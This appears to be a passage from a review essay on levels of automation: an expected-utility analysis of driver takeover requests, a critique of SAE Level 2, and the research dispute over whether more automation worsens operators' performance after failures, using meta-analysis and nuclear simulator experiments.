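At Level 3 the person may stop watching the road but has to take over when the car asks. The 2016 edition assumes that the system switches itself off a suitable time after the request. Inagaki (2018), in *何のための自動運転？* ("What is automated driving for?"), a lecture in Japanese, asks what happens if the driver does not react. A car at 120 kilometres per hour covers 333 metres in ten seconds, and the driver has to look up, understand the situation and take control within that distance. Even professionals can fail at this. In 2009 the autopilot of Air France flight 447 disconnected at high altitude after airspeed readings became inconsistent. The pilots mishandled the aircraft, and it crashed into the Atlantic.

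In 2018, Inagaki and Sheridan used Sheridan's levels to generate different versions of the request, adding a level 6.5 at which the computer announces an action and performs it immediately. They compared the versions by expected utility, which weights the value of each outcome by its probability. Let *p* be the probability that the driver takes over, *a* the benefit when the driver does so, *b* the benefit when the car brings itself to safety, and *c* the harm when nobody controls the car. At level 6 the driver can also refuse, with probability *v*.

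| Request to the driver | If the driver does nothing | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| SAE version: take over within a set time | The system switches off when the time is up | *pa* − (1 − *p*)*c* |
| Level 5: take over, and the system will switch off once you have | The car keeps control and brings itself to safety | *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* |
| Level 6: take over within a set time, or refuse | The system switches off, but after a refusal the car keeps control | *pa* + *vb* − (1 − *p* − *v*)*c* |
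| Level 6.5: take over now | The system switches off at once | Same form as the SAE version, with lower *p* and *a* |

Level 5 scores highest, followed by level 6, the SAE version and level 6.5. Level 5 scores (1 − *p*)(*b* + *c*) more than the SAE version, a difference that is positive whenever a controlled stop is better than no control. If nine drivers in ten respond, and *a* is 1, *b* is 0.8 and *c* is 20, the SAE version scores −1.1 and level 5 scores 0.98.

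The calculation assumes that drivers are equally likely to respond to either request, although people who know that the car will look after itself might try less hard. This hardly matters with the numbers above, because level 5 would score 0.8 even if nobody responded, and the SAE version would score higher only if more than 99 per cent of drivers took over.

Inagaki and Sheridan also considered having the car brake gently as it makes the request, which gives the driver more time and should reduce panic. Braking improves the SAE version because more drivers will take over before the system switches off. At level 5, it helps only if the driver would handle the emergency better than the car. Otherwise, it encourages the driver to take over when the car would do better.

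The 2014 edition of the SAE standard had a level called High Automation, at which the car asks the driver to take over but continues safely if the driver does not. Inagaki and Sheridan propose that SAE either put this level back between Levels 3 and 4 or redefine Level 3 to include it. They do not think that being able to always bring itself to safety puts a car at Level 4, as an engineer might object, because a Level 4 car must not depend on anyone being ready to respond. Their argument against building a car that switches off when the driver does not respond is convincing, whatever the level is called. Kaber had wanted the opposite change to Level 3, with the driver doing more of the monitoring.

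The analysis also best illustrates Sheridan's modest view of his own scale, since it used the levels to list the options and a separate calculation to choose among them. Inagaki adds that "modes" might have been a better word for the driving levels, since a higher level is not a better one. SAE International has since revised the standard, most recently in the April 2021 edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, which it prepared with the International Organization for Standardization.

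### Level 2 and the work left to the driver

Canellas and Haga, who had studied automation in aviation and military operations, criticize Level 2. They begin with Walter Huang, an engineer who died in March 2018 when his Tesla hit a highway barrier in California. Tesla denied responsibility, saying he must have ignored the road despite the car's warnings. Canellas and Haga count six fatal accidents with automated vehicles, five of which involved Teslas at Level 2.

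At this level, the standard assigns steering and speed to the car and "the remainder" of the task to the driver, which Canellas and Haga call leftover allocation. The driver has to monitor a machine for long periods, which people do badly, decide when it is no longer safe to use, and then immediately take over all the driving. They compare the driver to someone doing a job with a teammate, where only the teammate has read the instructions. If the teammate fails, that person must take over without warning and finish the job, and takes all the blame if it goes wrong. Canellas and Haga argue that because researchers have known about these problems for decades, the accidents were foreseeable and courts could hold designers liable for not taking precautions.

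SAE answers in its standard that the taxonomy "is not a specification and imposes no requirements". Sheridan said much the same about his levels. But this defence weakens once a regulator adopts the categories. According to Canellas and Haga, Level 2 was the highest level that manufacturers could sell without formal regulation in many US states, so the level a manufacturer assigned to its own feature had legal consequences.

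Their evidence supports a narrower claim than their title makes. Research on monitoring gives good reason to expect inattentive drivers at Level 2, but a handful of deaths cannot show that these cars are more dangerous than ordinary ones without a comparison of crash rates. The deaths also cannot show how much the classification contributed, as opposed to the cars or their marketing, because a manufacturer could have built the same system if nobody had numbered the levels.

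Inagaki sees a problem with an obvious remedy, monitoring the driver. A camera can check where the driver's eyes point, but not whether the driver is thinking about the road. If the driver doesn't respond to warnings and the system then switches itself off, it hands the car to someone who has just shown no sign of being ready.

The levels have also had trouble with clear communication, the task that SAE did claim for them. In a March 2022 letter to SAE, Auto Innovators (2022), a carmakers' association, complained of "persistent confusion among consumers and policymakers" about the difference between Level 2 and Levels 3 to 5, especially over what the person in the driver's seat is responsible for. Carmakers have their own reasons for wanting that responsibility to be clear, but they were also among the scale's main users.

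## Whether more automation has predictable effects on professionals

Designers could accept a crude scale if it let them predict how people would perform, and the lumberjack effect is meant to make that possible. The name comes from a remark about trees, that the higher they are, the farther they fall. Its proponents expect more automation to improve routine performance, lower workload, weaken situation awareness, and worsen performance after the automation fails.

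Wickens, Sheridan's coauthor in 2000, introduced this idea with other colleagues and has defended it since. It goes well beyond the 1978 scale, which included no predictions about people's performance. But Sheridan and Parasuraman wrote in 2000 that designers should weigh the benefits of reliable automation against the harm from a failure multiplied by its probability. To make that calculation, a designer has to know how much the harm grows as the degree of automation rises.

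### Eighteen experiments

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original researchers had reported the size of their effects, so Onnasch's group ranked the conditions in each experiment, first by degree of automation and then by results. Two conditions tied on results unless the difference between them was statistically significant, which by convention means that chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 5 per cent of the time (*p* < .05).

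Kendall's tau measures how well two rank orders agree, from +1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Suppose operators do significantly better with the highest of three degrees of automation than with the other two, which do not differ. Two of the three pairs fit the predicted order and one is a tie, so tau is 0.82. Tau ignores the size of the difference, so it would be 0.82 whether the operators were 5 per cent faster or twice as fast.

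| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | < .001 |
| Performance by hand after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 | .03 |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 | .056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | .049 |

All four averages are in the predicted direction, but the last two are borderline, and in two experiments awareness was better with more automation. A decade later, Johnson (2025) still described the trade-offs as "clear".

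Onnasch's group also separately analysed six experiments comparing automation that only supplies or analyses information with automation that helps to choose an action. In this comparison, the average for performance after a breakdown was −0.90. The group advised designers to keep people involved in choosing actions wherever taking over by hand is a serious concern. In the conflict warning for air traffic controllers, that would mean letting the computer project the paths but leaving the controller to work out the turn. This advice is unusually specific, but only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and Onnasch and her colleague Dietrich Manzey coauthored both.

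Some designs have no clear rank. Onnasch's group acknowledged that they could not compare a high level at an early stage with a low level at a late one, though none of their 18 experiments required it. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, found a worse problem in a realistic setting when they reanalysed a 1998 experiment from the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme with a nuclear control-room simulator in Norway. Two process experts and a nuclear engineer had sorted six scenarios by level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the sorting from records of how often and how long the automatic devices had acted. They could not, and found that they could justify almost any classification by changing the formula.

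### The experiments without students

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning objected that only four experiments used anyone else, and that some of those participants were not doing their own jobs. Gloria Calhoun and colleagues tested military personnel who were new to routing drones, and Cummings and Mitchell gave active-duty personnel a futuristic drone mission. Metzger and Parasuraman tested air traffic controllers, and Sarter and Schroeder tested airline pilots in a full-scope simulator, a working replica of the whole system.

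Jamieson and Skraaning tabulated the results and added two experiments on computerised procedures in nuclear plants. The figures below are values of tau, and a dash marks a blank in their table. Two further columns, for side tasks, contained only zeros and blanks.

| Experiment | Participants | Routine performance | After a breakdown | Workload | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calhoun and colleagues, 2009 | Military personnel new to the task | −0.82 | – | – | 0 |
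| Cummings and Mitchell, 2007 | Active-duty military personnel | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005 | Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sarter and Schroeder, 2001 | Airline pilots | +1 | – | – | – |
| First nuclear experiment | Mostly engineers, working alone | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second nuclear experiment | Licensed operators in crews | 0 | – | 0 | +1 |

Jamieson and Skraaning saw little support here for the lumberjack effect in complex work, but there is little evidence against it either. Of the four older experiments, only Metzger and Parasuraman's has an entry for performance after a breakdown, the part of the prediction that matters most for safety.

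The zeros are also hard to interpret, because a tie can mean that two conditions were equal or that the experiment was too small to detect a difference. Cummings and Mitchell had three people in each condition. According to Endsley, performance was worse under high automation (*p* = .07), but the ranking records this result as a zero.

Calhoun's experiment had six participants. Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, report its main result, that people took longer to plan routes under high automation because they spent time checking an imperfect aid. That accounts for the −0.82. Endsley points to a weaker trend in the same experiment, in which people were slower with high automation when the aid was unreliable (*p* = .16). This trend fits the lumberjack effect, but a ranking based on significance would treat it the same as two identical averages.

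The entries for fully qualified professionals raise other doubts. Endsley reports that Metzger and Parasuraman's controllers did better in normal conditions with an aid for detecting conflicts between aircraft (*p* = .01), so the experiment's score of zero for routine performance is hard to explain. Onnasch's group cited Sarter and Schroeder's pilots as an example of the whole trade-off, including worse performance when the automation failed. The table shows only the benefit, probably because its failure column is limited to complete breakdowns. So there was a little evidence for the effect in professionals.

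### A stuck valve in a nuclear simulator

The second nuclear experiment became the centre of the dispute after Jamieson and Skraaning published it in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Researchers at Halden had collected the data in 2002 for a study not planned as a test of the lumberjack effect.

Eight crews of three licensed operators carried out plant procedures under four degrees of automation. In one condition they followed the procedures manually, and in the other three a computerised procedure system did progressively more of the work. Every crew worked in all four conditions.

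Each scenario began with a periodic test of the system that relieves pressure in the plant. For about half an hour the crew opened and closed 16 pilot valves and checked that the relief valves closed. One relief valve stuck open, and the procedure system could not go on to the next step. The right response was to close a block valve coupled to the stuck valve.

The experimenters then caused a disturbance elsewhere, such as a leak in the turbine hall, that brought the relief system back into use. The crew had to close the block valve quickly, or the plant would lose coolant and its temperature would fall fast. Finally, the reactor shut down automatically, which exposed the stuck valve again.

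The degree of automation had no significant effect on response time, task performance or workload. Measured situation awareness rose with more automation. This trend was significant (*p* = .01) and accounted for 30 per cent of the variation in scores, although Jamieson and Skraaning give a borderline *p* of .05 for the overall difference between the four conditions.

By contrast, the operators rated their cooperation with the system lower when there was more automation, and they reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty. Both effects were significant. Jamieson and Skraaning nevertheless concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

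### Did the automation fail?

In 2020 Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, welcomed an experiment with professionals but objected that the failure it tested was a stuck valve in the plant, while the procedure system kept working. An aid that helps people manage faults might well help them manage a stuck valve, so it would not be surprising if more automation of this kind did no harm. They argued that in a proper test, the procedure system would become unavailable or recommend a wrong step.

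Endsley accepted the other objections that Wickens and colleagues made, but on this one she sided with the experimenters. She thought the stuck valve was representative of many real automation failures. The procedure system also stopped when the valve stuck, and the crew had to find the solution themselves. This is close to what Onnasch's group had meant by a breakdown, after which operators resume the task by hand. The experiment was therefore a reasonable test of an aid that stops working, but it has no bearing on an aid that gives bad advice, such as a conflict warning that recommends a turn towards another aircraft.

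Skraaning and Jamieson later divided automation failures into types so that experimenters could stage a wider range of them. An elementary failure is the loss of an automatic function, for instance through a programming error or a power cut. A systemic failure comes from how connected parts interact, as when the Boeing 737 MAX software acted on a bad sensor reading. In a breakdown of human-automation interaction, people cannot follow what the automation is doing, as with the unnoticed throttle mode on Asiana flight 214. Skraaning and Jamieson put inadequate training, fatigue and similar causes in a separate group.

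They had suspected that experimenters almost always stage a sudden, unexplained loss of function. Kanaan and Donmez found otherwise for road vehicles. The car entered an unexpected or hidden mode in 82 driving experiments, while only two staged a systemic failure.

Endsley objected that nobody had shown that people respond differently to different types of automation failure. Skraaning and Jamieson agreed that this evidence was missing, and said in 2024 that they were running simulator experiments on systemic failures in nuclear plants. If the type matters, a single forecast of performance "when the automation fails" will average quite different events together.

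### Awareness and the operators' opinions

Wickens and colleagues also rejected the finding that awareness had improved. After each scenario, the operators rated the importance of eight measurements of the plant's state, and the experimenters scored whether the ratings agreed with those of experts. An operator can know that a valve is important without knowing whether it is open, so the questionnaire partly tests general knowledge of the plant. Endsley added that by the end of a scenario, operators may have worked out what went wrong even if they were confused when it happened.

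Skraaning and Jamieson answered that no measure of awareness is well validated for process control, and that stopping a simulation to question the crew may disturb the work. Halden researchers had earlier tracked where operators looked, and in two experiments the eye-tracking scores correlated moderately with the answers operators gave when the simulation paused. The questionnaire was meant to capture some of the same attention to important information with much less effort. The correlation is evidence for the eye tracking, but only indirectly for the questionnaire.

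Their complaint of a double standard was stronger, because Onnasch's group had accepted operators' errors as a sign of lost awareness, and errors are also an indirect measure. Shayne Loft, a psychologist who runs experiments on automation, understood why they had avoided interruptions but doubted that the questionnaire measured what operators knew in the period before the failure. The reported improvement is therefore weak evidence against the lumberjack effect.

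The operators' ratings are a bigger problem for the experimenters. Wickens and colleagues thought the ratings deserved more weight because the questions dealt directly with out-of-the-loop problems. Loft agreed, arguing that experts learn to judge when extra demands would exceed their capacity, so their unease may be a warning even if their performance has not yet suffered.

Skraaning and Jamieson replied that the crews might have disliked the automation because it was new to them, and that the lumberjack model makes no prediction about opinions. They wrote that there would be no reason to run experiments if researchers trusted opinions blindly. That is partly fair, but they rely on a questionnaire of uncertain meaning that the same operators filled in to show that awareness improved, so they can't easily discount the difficulties those operators reported.

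The experiment also did not measure routine performance. Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledged this in the published article, although they had listed the experiment's result under routine performance in their 2018 table. Wickens and colleagues said that without this measure, the experiment could not test a trade-off between routine conditions and failures. The first nuclear experiment had measured performance in both. Participants worked more efficiently with automated procedures in routine conditions, and the degree of automation made no difference after a failure. But most of them were engineers, not licensed operators, and they did not have to use the procedure system. Even without a routine measure, the second experiment could test half of the lumberjack effect, which is the prediction that more automation leads to worse performance after a failure.

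### How much a null result proves

Wickens and colleagues suspected that eight crews were too few to reveal a difference. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning responded to each criticism and kept their sceptical conclusion. They conceded that the experiment's statistical power, its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size, may have been rather low. So they added comparable data from two more scenarios in the same series, which raised the power to 0.94. The degree of automation still had no significant effect on response time (*p* = .78) or task performance (*p* = .70).

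This is a good answer, and Endsley did not address it when she repeated the criticism in 2024. The answer does not rule out a small effect, because statistical power depends on the effect size that the researchers assume. The meta-analysis cannot be used to choose that size, because it kept the order of the results but discarded the amounts.

Loft suggested using Bayesian statistics instead. A *p* of .78 means that the data are compatible with no effect, but they may be compatible with a modest one too. A Bayes factor compares the two possibilities directly:

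Bayes factor = probability of the data if there is no effect ÷ probability of the data if there is an effect

A Bayes factor of 6 in favour of no effect means the data are six times as probable without an effect as with one. On the scale Loft uses, a factor above 3 is weak evidence, above 5 moderate and above 10 strong. He recommended the method for new experiments and for reanalysing existing experiments in which experts took part.

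Skraaning and Jamieson were wary because the analyst has to specify in advance which effects are plausible, and that choice can be subjective. The requirement might be useful in this dispute, because defenders of the lumberjack effect would have to state how much worse they expect a crew to perform at each degree of automation. Designers need the same figure to weigh the consequences of a failure.

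Another weakness Endsley identified is that every scenario involved a stuck valve, so the crews had reason to expect one after the first. No statistical method can fix this. Skraaning and Jamieson pointed out that they had randomised the order of the conditions, and that crews still differed widely in whether and when they used the block valve. Randomising spreads the effects of practice across the conditions, but it does not make the later failures unexpected. Loft notes that people often miss the first failure of an automated system and then get better at catching later ones. Operators of modern systems may go years without a failure, but most experiments stage several in one session.

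### Accidents and probabilities

Endsley also classified 26 aviation accidents and incidents from a list that Gawron compiled in 2019, and found problems with awareness or being out of the loop in 58 per cent of them. The people involved were professionals at work, so the problem is not confined to students in laboratories. But the list contains only flights on which something went wrong with automation, so it cannot show whether the risk rises from one degree of automation to the next, or how many accidents the same systems prevented.

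Some evidence from Halden has the opposite bias. In a 2009 experiment, automation took a simulated nuclear plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when systems failed. Researchers searched the records for signs that crews had fallen out of the loop and asked experts to examine 17 probable cases. Jamieson and Skraaning report that the expected decline in performance did not appear. The experiment looked only at a high level of automation, so it had no lower level for comparison.

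Endsley argued that a few contrary experiments could not refute the lumberjack effect, because the claim is only that more automation makes out-of-the-loop problems more probable. Clear displays and good training can reduce that probability, and competing tasks can raise it. She thought the nuclear crews might have had clear displays and no competing tasks. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that she was plainly wrong about the tasks, since the crews had to deal with several problems at once.

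They also insisted that the model predicts a general effect of the degree of automation, so its defenders should either demonstrate that effect in realistic settings or rewrite the model to include the other conditions. This is a reasonable demand. Even an effect on probabilities would appear as an average difference if enough crews took part. And if a better display can cancel the effect, designers who know only the degree of automation cannot predict much.

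Wickens and colleagues themselves wrote that whether the effect applies to real work "remains an open issue". Xing and Hughes Green, writing about nuclear regulation, agreed with Jamieson and Skraaning that simple laboratory experiments generally do not predict how people perform with automation in complex process control.

Loft offers a plausible reason for the difference. In most laboratory studies, including his own, the automation fails at random, so participants can learn how often it fails but not when to expect it. In aviation and defence, he has seen operators learn which circumstances make a system unreliable and prepare to intervene. A controller might know, for example, that a conflict warning is unreliable when aircraft are manoeuvring around a storm. Such experience could protect professionals from the lumberjack effect, but they would not yet have it with a newly installed system.
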